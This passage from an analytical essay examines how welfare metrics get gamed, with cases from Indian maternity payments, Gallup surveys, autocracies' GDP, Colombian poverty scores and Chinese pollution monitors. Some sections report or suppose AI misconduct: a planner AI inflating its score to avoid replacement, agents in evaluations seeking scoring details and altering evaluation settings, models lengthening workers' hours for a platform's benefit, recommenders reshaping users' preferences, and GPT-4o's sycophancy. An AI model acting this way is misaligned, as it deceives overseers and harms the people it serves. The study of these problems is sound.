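Powell-Jackson and colleagues instead asked whether outcomes improved more in districts where the programme had spread further. Newborn deaths fell from 33.0 per 1,000 live births before the programme to 26.6 during it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the programme worked. But the fall was not clearly larger where more women received the money. Comparing districts is better than matching individual women, but the districts that expanded the programme fastest may also have been the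 keenest to improve maternity care. The paper therefore makes no strong causal claim.

The estimate is also imprecise. An earlier version of the analysis could rule out only reductions of more than 8.7 deaths per 1,000, so it is consistent with the reduction of 2.3 that Lim and colleagues found. The programme may therefore have saved some newborns on average, even if Andrew and Vera-Hernández are right that it increased deaths in the worst-equipped districts. The effect on mothers is even less clear. IHME, the research institute behind the *Lancet* evaluation, acknowledged that the data could not show whether maternal deaths were falling.

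### Why clinic births stopped meaning better care

The programme paid mothers and health workers but gave facilities no extra money for the additional deliveries. Two years before the launch, only 16.5 percent of districts in the target areas met the government's standard for nurses and midwives in larger facilities. In the districts with less capacity, the average larger facility went from 1.9 to 4.8 deliveries a day.

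Andrew and Vera-Hernández conclude that some of the harm probably fell on women who would have gone to a hospital even without the payment and now found it overcrowded. A rough calculation supports this. If the harm had fallen only on the extra 8 percent of births that the payments moved into facilities, the death rate among those births would have had to rise by about 11 percentage points, to around four times the usual level, which is hard to believe. In the published version of the paper, Andrew and Vera-Hernández add that the harm was greatest in complicated births and that care after birth got worse.

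Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example is a close parallel, because the relation there also holds until the planner acts on it at scale. In 2004, a woman giving birth in a clinic shared the attention of staff who handled about two deliveries a day. After the programme began, a clinic birth no longer meant the same thing, although the statistics counted it in the same way.

The payments had other effects that a count of clinic births did not measure. The share of children who were up to date with their vaccinations fell by about 2 percentage points, presumably because the same staff had less time for vaccinations. Some women switched from private to public facilities, which raised the count without reducing home births. More women started breastfeeding within an hour of birth, which was a benefit. More women also became pregnant, since a payment for giving birth rewards getting pregnant.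 Powell-Jackson and colleagues warn that the additional pregnancies could undermine the aim of reducing deaths.

### What better causal knowledge can fix

A more capable planner might well have avoided the overcrowding. The facility survey that Andrew and Vera-Hernández used to measure capacity dates from 2003, before the programme began. Anyone who combined it with a forecast of the extra deliveries could have seen which hospitals would struggle. Powell-Jackson and colleagues recommend improving the quality of care before encouraging people to use it.

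Even a careful experiment could have missed the problem. Suppose the government had paid a random half of the women in each district and compared their babies with everyone else's. Paid and unpaid women would have used the same overcrowded wards, so overcrowding would have harmed both groups, and the comparison would have shown little of that harm. To detect it, the government would have had to compare whole districts, for example by drawing lots to decide which ones started first. A planner therefore needs some idea of how a policy might do harm before it can design a trial that would detect that harm.

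More computing power doesn't by itself enable a planner to distinguish what causes welfare from what only correlates with it. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton tested standard learning algorithms on a toy problem in which one variable is correlated with the goal but does not reliably cause it. An off-policy method, which can learn from actions chosen under a different policy from the one it is evaluating, acted as if the variable caused the goal. An on-policy method, which learns from the results of the policy it is currently following, did not. Ministries face a similar choice between relying on old records and observing the effects of their own policies.

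*On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) concludes that when a system learns from data with a causal structure but ignores that structure, the metric it optimizes becomes misaligned with the true goal. The paper distinguishes three structures that involve the goal, the metric and the variables the system learns from. One is ordinary confounding, as with wealth in the clinic example. The others are a new pattern called mirror confounding and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work.

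Their result gives some support to the economists who blame Goodhart effects on ignorance. But learning the causal structure does not necessarily make a metric safe to maximize, because a planner that knows the full causal structure knows both what improves people's lives and which variables affect only the survey.

### Ten times the size of a recession

Gallup, the American polling company, accidentally measured the effect of one of those variables. From January 2008 its interviewers asked roughly 1,000 Americans a day to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. They asked about politics first, as Gallup had long done. From 6 January 2009 they dropped the political questions for a random half of respondents, and Gallup analysts soon noticed that the people still asked about politics seemed to rate their lives lower.

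Deaton (2012) reports in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* that the political questions lowered the national average by about 0.6 of a rung. In the same survey, unemployed people were about 0.8 of a rung below people with full-time jobs. Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average as much.

Deaton also worked out what the financial crisis should have done to the average. Unemployment rose by at most 5 percentage points, and income fell by at most 5 percent. With the survey's own estimates of how much each matters, the expected fall is

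0.05 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.06 of a rung.

The worst recession since the 1930s lowered the average answer by a tenth as much as asking a few questions about politicians did. A month of interviews, with some 30,000 respondents, gives an average with a standard error of about 0.02, which is only just precise enough to detect the fall caused by the recession.

The political questions distorted the measured effect of the crisis. In the uncorrected figures, Americans' average ladder score had more than recovered by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising. The largest jump in the three years came on 6 April 2009, when Gallup inserted a question about satisfaction with one's personal life between the political questions and the ladder question. This reduced the gap between the two halves of the sample from 0.6 to less than 0.1. In Deaton's corrected series, the average was 7.07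 in January 2008 and still only 6.99 in December 2010.

Gallup wasn't trying to raise the scores, but a planner could do so deliberately by asking about politics in the baseline year and dropping the questions afterwards. Deaton estimates that a real improvement as large as the April jump would require GDP per head to more than double.

The trick works only once, since nobody can drop the same questions twice, and anyone who reads both questionnaires can see it. It also gives no district an advantage over another if all of them use the same form. But question order is only one item on Frey and Gallus's list of ways to manipulate a happiness index, and a planner that understands survey responses well will probably find others that nobody has listed.

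A more lasting problem is that real improvements in people's lives change the average only slightly. If a good policy raises it by a few hundredths of a rung, a planner can get the same rise with a tiny manipulation of the measurement.

### Official growth and lights at night

Deaton's finding shows that it can be easy to change a welfare metric without changing welfare, but it does not show that governments do this. Researchers can check for it in GDP figures using satellite records of how much light each country gives off at night, because those records do not pass through a statistical office.

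Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a study last revised in 2022, compares the two. The basic equation is

ln(GDP) = a × ln(lights) + b × autocracy + c × ln(lights) × autocracy + country and year effects.

The coefficient a is roughly the percentage by which reported GDP rises when lights grow by 1 percent in a full democracy, and c is how much that response increases as a country becomes more autocratic. Country effects remove lasting differences between countries, such as heavier use of street lighting, and year effects remove changes common to every country. Martinez assumes that c would be close to zero if all governments reported honestly.

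The final version of the paper covers 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, its main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. At that rate, an economy that grew by 52 percent over 21 years would have reported growth of 75 percent.

A gap in c could have innocent causes, so where and when it appears is more persuasive evidence. In a 2018 draft, Martinez found a larger gap in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that initially qualified for concessional aid, the gap emerged only after their income passed the eligibility limit, when they no longer gained by looking poor. It appeared in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own figures, but not in household consumption,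 exports or imports, which surveys and trading partners can confirm. It was absent in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing data.

Lights may relate to GDP differently in autocracies for reasons unrelated to lying. Martinez tested several, including the mix of industries, urbanization, access to electricity and the competence of statistical offices, and none explained the gap. But lights are a rougher guide to growth than economists once thought. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, reran the well-known study whose method Martinez extended. Once they stopped counting the contribution of the year effects, lights explained 21 percent of the changes in GDP within countries, not 77 percent.

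They also found that the link between night-time light and GDP varies with the period, the satellite, the size of the area and whether it is urban. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP grows. If many rich democracies followed that pattern, the response of GDP to light would look smaller in democracies even if every country reported its GDP accurately.

Gibson and colleagues were writing about estimates of local growth, not autocracies, and a noisy link does not by itself create a gap between regimes. Street lighting also seems unlikely to explain a gap that emerges when a country stops qualifying for aid. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate growth therefore seems fairly good, but the 35 percent figure is much less certain. *Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents a series that corrects for several known faults in the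 satellite data, which would allow a better test.

Some of the exaggeration may come from subordinates who mislead their own government, and the equation cannot separate that from exaggeration ordered from the top. Neither seems to require much capability. The governments with the largest gap have more control, since they face fewer independent courts, journalists and opposition parties that could expose a false number, but they are not known for superior forecasting.

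Greater capability would probably help such a government avoid detection. Clumsy forgery raises only the components of GDP that nobody can check, which is the pattern Martinez found. A more capable government would make the components agree with each other and with whatever outsiders use to verify them. Even lights can be faked at some expense. In one experiment, researchers set up banks of 1,000-watt lamps in the wilderness, and a satellite detected them on about half the nights.

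### Wanting the goal or wanting the score

Whether a planner would use such methods depends on its goal. Let G again be how well people live and M the metric. A planner that aims to improve lives picks the action a with the highest E[G | do(a)], while one that aims to raise the score picks the action with the highest E[M | do(a)].

Suppose the planner has the budget for only one of two changes. Treating chronic pain would raise both the goal G and the score M by 0.2, while dropping the political questions would raise M by 0.6 and leave G unchanged. A planner that maximizes M would drop the questions, even though only the treatment would raise G.

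The planner that wants to improve lives would not be fooled by its own manipulation either, provided it remembers what it did. If it drops the questions and the average rises by 0.6, the rise is no evidence of success, because the planner would expect the same rise if nobody's life had changed. Worse, if it changes the questionnaire in the same year as it introduces the treatment, it will have more trouble telling whether the treatment worked.

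A planner that treats the metric only as evidence has a reason to protect it. Gallup, for example, split its sample because it wanted to know what its respondents thought. A more capable planner of this kind should be better at noticing when its own actions have contaminated the evidence. If a government runs a cheerful publicity campaign and then takes the survey results as proof that its policies work, it has made a causal mistake that better knowledge would correct.

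A planner that wants the goal itself may still manipulate the metric as a means to that goal, because other people read the metric and act on it. A government that sincerely cares about its citizens might inflate the growth figures before an election because it believes the opposition would ruin the hospitals. An AI planner might do the same if it expected its operators to replace it with a worse system after a bad score. A more capable planner would be better at recognizing when manipulation would help. Wanting the goal removes the direct motive to manipulate, but people can rely on a planner's reports only if it also values honesty or cannot alter the figures.

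It is also hard to tell whether a planner pursues better lives or only a higher score. If an AI system is trained with rewards for a higher score, and can raise the score during training only by improving people's lives, either kind of planner will earn the same rewards. The two behave differently only once they can manipulate the score, which may not happen until the system is in use. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that, in incidents the previous month, AI agents under evaluation had sought out information on how they were being scored. According to OpenAI, some also changed evaluation settings.

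A planner that aims only to raise its score can do harm without falsifying the figures. Suppose two planners in 2005 had known everything Andrew and Vera-Hernández later found about Indian hospitals. In districts that lacked midwives, a planner that wanted fewer deaths would have hired them before offering payments for clinic births, while one rewarded for the number of clinic births would have had no reason to delay the payments.

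## Gaming by citizens and officials

The Indian health workers who earned 600 rupees for each woman they brought to a clinic had their own reason to raise the number of clinic births. Many people have a similar incentive to influence a welfare metric once the planner uses it to decide who gets aid, insurance or a promotion. When they act on that incentive, the planner faces adversarial Goodhart. The planner may then draw wrong conclusions from its past data, because the people in those data were not yet trying to influence the metric.

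### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made this point about economic forecasting in 1976. Governments used statistical models to estimate how people had responded to past changes, such as how much more they spent when their income rose. They then predicted the effects of new policies by assuming that people would keep responding the same way. Lucas objected that people's responses depend on the policy they expect. A household that gets a one-off tax rebate may save most of it, but one that expects the same rebate every year will probably spend more. A model built from years of one-off rebates will therefore underestimate the effect of a permanent tax cut on spending, and more years of the same data won't correct the error.

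The critique applies to welfare metrics whenever people know how the planner will use their answers. Owning a flat-screen television is a reasonable sign that a household isn't poor, but a household may not report owning one if it suspects it could lose benefits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite an Indonesian study in which asking about these televisions in a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey.

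### When faking is worth the cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents a simple model of this kind of gaming. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school might want to admit pupils partly by the number of books at home. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that no one reads.

In the model, the planner first publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. A person whose true feature is x then presents whichever feature y maximizes

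f(y) − c(x, y),

where c is the cost of passing from x to y. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so people change their feature only if they can reach an accepted value for less than 2. The planner wants to classify people by their true features but sees only the ones they present.

In an example adapted from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), a programme should help everyone whose need score is 50 or more. Help is worth £100 to each applicant, and each extra point costs £40 to fake, so nobody will fake more than two points. If the planner sets the pass mark at 50, people at 48 and 49 will fake their way in. If the planner raises it to 52, nobody below 50 will find faking worthwhile, and the programme will help exactly the right people. However, people whose true scores are 50 and 51 will have to spend £80 and £40 on faking to get help they were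 already entitled to.

The planner can restore accuracy this way only because faking a point costs every applicant the same. Suppose a second group of applicants can fake a point for £10, perhaps because they know somebody in the office, and so will fake up to nine points. The table assumes one applicant from each group at every score.

| Pass mark | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly refused | Total mistakes |
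|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 52 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 55 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 59 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Every pass mark produces at least seven mistakes. The applicants it wrongly refuses all need help and are bad at faking. Similarly, and more generally, *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds that defending a rule against gaming burdens the people it classifies, and that the difference in burden between two groups grows quickly as their costs diverge.

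The planner in this example already knows everybody's costs and still makes seven mistakes, so more intelligence would not help it if it can only set the mark. It would have to find a feature that is harder to fake. With many features, finding the best rule can be difficult. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for some kinds of cost, but prove that in general no efficient method can come close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes finding the best rule as computationally intractable.

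### A poverty score in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia began interviewing poor households and scoring each family from 0 (the poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) shows how gaming of the scores changed once officials learned the formula.

At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. Local politicians conducted more interviews than usual around elections, which was opportunistic but not necessarily corrupt. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, there were sharply fewer people with scores just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years.

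Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score, show no such drop at 47. Camacho and Conover also showed that the formula does not produce more combinations of answers just below the threshold. They found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to their neighbours', and 97 percent of them scored below the threshold. One municipality recorded interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all of whom scored 31.

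A case like that requires somebody with access to the records, so Camacho and Conover mainly blame local politicians. The drop at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election, when voters' gratitude was most useful to politicians. Citizens also seem to have gamed the interview, since there are stories of families who hid their belongings or borrowed children for it.

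By a rough calculation, officials or others changed the scores of about three million people, at a cost of around 7 percent of the health and social security budget. It is less clear whether this made Colombians worse off. Someone with a true score of 50 may well have needed health insurance, and according to the paper, the fraud could have done good if the people it helped were truly in need. But if they qualified through political connections, they took money that could have gone to poorer families.

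The government wrote a new questionnaire for a second census, which started in 2003, and kept the formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite later research that still found manipulation by individuals.

### Testing a rule that expects gaming

People can work out a secret rule from its decisions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, repeat a press report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender with 30 SIM cards for several months, learned how it approved loans, and took $30,000 in one day. They wanted to know whether a planner could publish its rule instead of keeping it secret, and account for the gaming in advance.

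In an experiment in Kenya, 1,557 people used an app that recorded how they used their phones. For some weeks the app paid everyone the same amount. It then paid for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to show how easily people could change each one. Participants found it easier to change their texts than their calls, and their outgoing messages than their incoming ones. The person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as the person at the 10th.

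The model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour with cost parameter c, a person will shift that behaviour by β/c. A standard rule ignores this shift. The robust rule chooses the weights that give the smallest average value of

(y − α − β × (x + β/c))²,

where y is the payment the planner would like to make, x is the person's natural behaviour and α is a constant.

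The standard rule for guessing who had a high income subtracted about 0.4 cents for each text sent and added about 0.6 cents for each outgoing call. At the estimated costs, people would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only 1.3 more calls. The robust rule therefore put almost three-quarters less weight on texts but only 13 percent less on calls.

In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a particular type of person, such as a high earner or an intelligent person. Only some participants saw the exact rule. Across all characteristics, the standard rule's typical error was $3.78 when it was secret and $4.64 when people could see it, an increase of 23 percent. The robust rule's error was $4.13 when people could see it, 9 percent above that of the secret standard rule. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was small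 enough that it could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a planner can account for gaming in advance. But the experiment was an easy test. Participants typically earned about $4 a week and had only days to respond, and phone use predicted income poorly to begin with. A rule that decides who gets health insurance would give people more reason to look for tricks that the researchers had not accounted for.

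Retraining the rule on newer data may be no substitute for understanding people's incentives. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show the danger, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but it returned to 4,200 in the next round. Each time the rule stopped rewarding the easily faked behaviour, people stopped faking it, so the behaviour looked informative again and the next version rewarded it. The robust rule had an error of about 7.

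Life satisfaction surveys are an extreme case, because people lose almost nothing by answering falsely. Frey (2012), in *Happiness And Public Policies*, contrasts this with national income, which people could distort only by buying things they don't want. In the model, however, what people gain by lying matters as much as what they lose. One answer among 30,000 barely changes a national average, so only people who enjoy making a political point have much reason to lie. Each answer would matter much more if a village's grant depended on 50 interviews.

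### Officials who report their own results

Local governments in China exaggerate growth because growth helps local officials win promotion. China's statisticians have long known this, so the National Bureau of Statistics adjusts the local figures before it publishes national GDP. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that this adjustment had averaged about 5 percent of GDP since the mid-2000s. To check whether it was large enough, they re-estimated output from value-added tax records and other figures that were harder for local officials to manipulate.

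The adjustment was about right until 2008. Afterwards local exaggeration grew and the adjustment didn't keep up, so official national growth was too high by nearly 2 percentage points a year. Over eight years, an error of that size makes the economy look about 13 percent larger than it is. The central government here was a fairly capable planner that knew about the gaming and allowed for it, but it ran into a version of the Lucas critique when officials began to exaggerate more than before. (Rulers who falsify national figures themselves are a different problem, since here the centre was among those misled.)

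From 2001 the government in England gave each hospital and ambulance trust between zero and three stars, largely for meeting targets on waiting times, and managers of trusts with no stars risked being fired. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence of gaming by the trusts. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside that limit. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit for emergency departments started only when the patient came in. At an eye hospital in Bristol, managers met a target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, which had no target, and the clinical director estimated that 25 people lost some of their sight as a result.

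Nevertheless, waits did fall. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the same regime. It found that the targets shortened waits for planned treatment in England, with no detectable decline in less closely monitored care or in patients' health at discharge. The waiting times came from hospital records, so some of the reported improvement could be false. But according to Bevan and Hood, auditors found deliberate misreporting at only three of the 41 trusts they checked.

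The two findings are compatible, because an average can hold steady while one eye hospital does serious harm. A long wait is also bad in itself, so the easiest way to shorten the recorded wait was often to treat the patient. In Colombia, by contrast, changing a family's score did not change how poor it was. Gaming therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether honest work or false reporting is the easier way to reach the target.

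### Taking the measurement away from officials

Better monitoring should make false reporting harder. China tested this with air pollution. Local officials used to measure and report pollution levels themselves, but in the early 2010s the central government installed automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to Beijing. Cities switched on different dates, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal–Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He et al., 2022) uses this to compare each station's reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, just before and just after the switch.

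Reported pollution rose by 35 percent immediately after the switch and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump in actual pollution, so officials had probably been underreporting it. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the false figures had kept people from protecting themselves.

Some officials then manipulated the air that the monitors sampled. In Xi'an, environmental officials got into a monitoring station and stuffed cotton yarn into the equipment to filter the air, and a court convicted seven people in 2017. A year later, a court convicted 16 people in Linfen for tampering with six stations about a hundred times, for instance by blocking the inlets or spraying them with water.

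Automation still looks like a clear improvement. Typing in a lower number was easy to do and hard to prove, whereas someone who blocks a monitor with cotton has to go to the station and may go to prison. The remaining gaming is also easier to detect, because a blocked monitor's readings will differ from those of other monitors nearby. But spraying water near a monitor does clean the air there, so an accurate reading from one street corner can still be misleading about the city.

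Much of what matters for welfare can't be measured by an instrument in the way that air pollution can. A planner can automate the collection of tax records or hospital admissions, but an automated survey of life satisfaction still depends on what people choose to answer. In Colombia, the central government had supplied the computer program that calculated the scores, and when Camacho and Conover recalculated them from the recorded answers, most matched. The fraud was mostly in the answers themselves, so a more secure calculation would have prevented little of it.

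### When both sides become more capable

A capable planner can look for features that are hard to fake. In Kenya, more complicated features were harder to manipulate. For example, people were slower to change how much their call lengths varied than to change their average call length. But an AI assistant that can interpret the rule could presumably help people fake complicated features too.

In the need-score example, suppose such assistants cut everybody's cost of faking from £40 to £10 a point. The planner can still classify everyone correctly by raising the pass mark from 52 to 59. But with one qualified applicant at each score, the total these applicants must spend on faking rises from £120 to £450. If only some applicants have assistants, the planner again faces the two groups in the table and makes at least seven mistakes about who needs help.

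The simulated workers in Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist learned, without being told to, to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low earnings. This saves money when the rate on additional income falls as people earn more. Suppose the rate is 60 percent on the first 50 coins and 20 percent on the rest. A worker who earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 30 each year, or 60 in total. A worker who earns nothing in the first year and 100 coins in the second pays 40.

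The AI planner did well in spite of this, but the programmers had written the workers' utility functions. Outside a simulation, economists usually infer something about welfare from people's choices, and AI agents may weaken that inference. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, consider workers who let an AI agent choose their hours. In the usual theory, a worker picks the hours that suit her best, so the pay for her last hour is worth about enough to her to make up for the effort. If a small tax change makes her work slightly less, the reduction in hours itself hardly affects her welfare. The government can then judge the tax mostly by how much money it transfers.

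An agent may choose different hours than the worker would, because it misunderstands her or because the platform that supplies it profits from more work. Suppose the last hour brings a worker £20 after tax but causes fatigue she would pay £26 to avoid. A tax that makes the agent cut this hour leaves her £6 better off, before counting the extra tax she pays on her other hours. If she would pay only £14 to avoid the fatigue, the same cut leaves her £6 worse off. Zhang and colleagues prove that two economies can have identical income distributions and identical responses to tax while the effects on welfare differ in this way. A planner with only the tax records cannot tell the two economies apart, however well it analyses the records.

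They also gave five language models a choice between 27 possible working weeks, each shown with a score representing the worker's welfare. When instructed to serve the worker, the models picked the highest score in all 450 runs. The researchers then added a platform's interest in more completed work and ran each model 720 times. Claude still chose the highest-scoring week in 711 runs. GPT-mini chose longer hours in 196 runs and shorter hours in 11, which added an average of 1.5 hours a week. Qwen lengthened the week in 132 runs and shortened it in 92. Its average rose by only 0.15 hours, so data on average income would show little of its effect, even though the loss in the workers' score was almost as large as with GPT-mini.

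The experiment used invented workers and described the platform's pressure only in the prompt, so it doesn't show how often real agents would do this. But it does show that the same model can be faithful or unfaithful depending on its instructions, and that different models react differently to the same conflict. Unlike the Colombian fraud, this problem doesn't require anyone to deceive the government. Even when the income figures are accurate, the planner may learn less from them about people's lives than before.

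### Replacing officials with AI agents

A government might hope to avoid much of this by having AI agents conduct the interviews, assess the claims and report the results. An agent has no election to win, so it would lack the motive that Camacho and Conover attribute to Colombian mayors. It could also keep a complete record of its questions and people's answers. If the mayors could not change those records, it would have been harder to enter 45,000 people with the same score in a day.

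But households could still hide a television, and agents can be rewarded in the same way as officials. If a ministry trains its agents to bring down recorded waiting times, they will have the same incentive as the English managers to leave patients in the ambulance. Paying officials a flat salary weakens that incentive. A planner could likewise avoid training its agents on the numbers they report, but it would then have to judge their work in some other way.

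Officials also gain a reason to control the agents' instructions. A mayor who could not alter a family's score might still choose the supplier of the interviewing system or ask for doubtful answers to be read more generously. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a similar change to the prompt altered some models' choices. They recommend that providers disclose their agents' objectives and let auditors compare instructions, recommendations and final actions. In an illustrative calculation, full audits did best in most of 42 scenarios. Disclosure alone did less well, partly because the researchers assumed that platforms would respond by capturing more of the benefit. They chose the inputs themselves, so the ranking is only suggestive.

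A single system could also spread one weakness to every municipality. Colombia had hundreds of municipalities with different officials, and the fraud was worse in some than in others. If they all used the same model, wording that led it to lower one family's score would probably work across the country. The central government could correct the fault everywhere at once, but only after noticing it, and it would no longer have honest municipalities to compare with the others. It could still have a comparison if it left some interviews to people, or to a different system whose operators gain nothing from the score.

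## Control over the people being measured

A ministry that replaces its interviewers with AI agents removes some people who might distort its figures, but also gains more control over the measurement. In most of the examples so far, the planner changed people's circumstances or the survey itself. A planner with more control can also change what people want, which people it counts and what they dare to say. Each of these changes can raise average life satisfaction without making anybody's life better.

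### How far a planner can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure an organization's control by how much it could change the people it deals with. They had internet platforms in mind. Let z(u) be the data about person u as things stand, and z_f(u) the data about the same person if the platform took action f. Performative power is then

P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

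where dist is whatever distance suits the question. A navigation app, to take an example from *Performative Prediction* (2023), has performative power over traffic if drivers change their routes when it changes its published predictions.

Suppose a government could run a publicity campaign that moves people's satisfaction answers by 0.2 points on average, or a benefit reform that moves them by 0.5. Its power over those answers is at least 0.5, the larger of the two effects. Any measured effect gives a lower bound, so the effect of Gallup's political questions implies that whoever writes the questionnaire has power of at least 0.6. The definition ignores whether a change is good or bad. It also doesn't require the government to know which action has the largest effect, so it measures control but not capability.

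Power lets a planner improve its predictions by steering people instead of learning more about them. Suppose half of a video site's viewers watch a channel for 10 minutes and half for 50, and the site cannot tell them apart. Its best guess for each viewer will be wrong by 20 minutes on average. The site can reduce this error by learning which viewers will watch for how long. It can also steer them, for instance by playing the next video automatically until nearly everybody watches for 50 minutes, and then guess 50. Steering improves the predictions without improving the site's understanding of its viewers.

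Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can beat learning from existing data by at most 4 × L × P, where L is how much the prediction loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the example L is 1, so a site that can shift viewing by only half a minute on average (P = 0.5) gains at most 2 minutes of accuracy from steering. They add that the distinction between learning and steering applies to other objectives too. A welfare planner needs some power over people's answers, because a good policy also changes them, but the power to change those answers by means other than changing people's lives is dangerous.

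A planner has less of this power when people have alternatives. In the earlier example, official help was worth £100 and each point of need cost £40 to fake. If a charity offers help worth £70, the official help is worth only £30 more, which is less than the cost of faking one point, so nobody will fake any. In a simple model with two rival firms, competition reduces each firm's power to zero, while a monopolist has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person. A national government resembles the monopolist because most citizens cannot easily leave their country. An AI system that dealt with every citizen individually would let the government set a separate rule for each of them.

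### Changing what people want

The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes reported satisfaction a poor guide to deprivation, because people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives often learn to hope for little. The remote settlement with its average of 9.7 arose without a planner, but a planner that controlled the schools and the news could produce more places like it.

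*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why a planner might change the people it measures even if it scores everything by their own judgments. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so he scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later showing at +100. The total reaches zero after two steps and +100 after three, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him. Average life satisfaction gives a planner a similar incentive, because people answer each year's survey by the standards they hold that year.

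Foresight can make this worse. Suppose a campaign to lower people's expectations annoys them, so that average satisfaction falls by one point for two years and then stays 0.1 points above its original level permanently. The campaign needs another 20 years to make up the loss. A government that looks 10 years ahead would reject it, but one that looks 50 years ahead would go through with it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with one possible, irreversible change of preferences. A planner with a long enough horizon will make the change if the person's long-run average score afterward is higher than the best they could have had without it. Short horizons also cause problems, since a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait even when it drives users away later.

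Judging everything by people's original standards doesn't solve the problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracies, the system will keep him believing in them. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that judges by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or is so restrictive that the system can often do nothing.

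A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang adds a planner that misjudges how easily people change. A recommender shows a user 100 items, each represented by a number. The user's original taste is 0.2, but the taste at any moment is a weighted average of 0.2 and everything shown so far:

current taste = (a × 0.2 + sum of the items shown) / (a + number of items shown).

A small a means that the user is easily hooked. The designers assumed that a was 50 when it was really 5. After ten items, they would expect the user's original taste to make up 83 percent of the current one, but it would make up only 33 percent. They tried 100,000 versions of the recommender that differed in how strongly they reacted to the user's feedback. Predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across these versions. Yet the version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only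 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539.

This result is less alarming than it looks. The satisfaction formula gives up to 100,000 for a perfect match with the user's current taste and about 100 for a miss of 0.1, so a few near-perfect matches dominate the total and small errors about the user have an enormous effect on it. The simulation also measures satisfaction against the user's taste after it has been altered. The low score therefore reflects a mistake about how fast taste changes, which a more capable planner could correct. It does not show whether the change was good for the user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

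### Language models and approval

Language models provide better evidence, because companies train them partly on people's approval. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that shaped GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, though the ratings were probably only part of the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The company trusted the users' ratings, launched the update and began to withdraw it within days.

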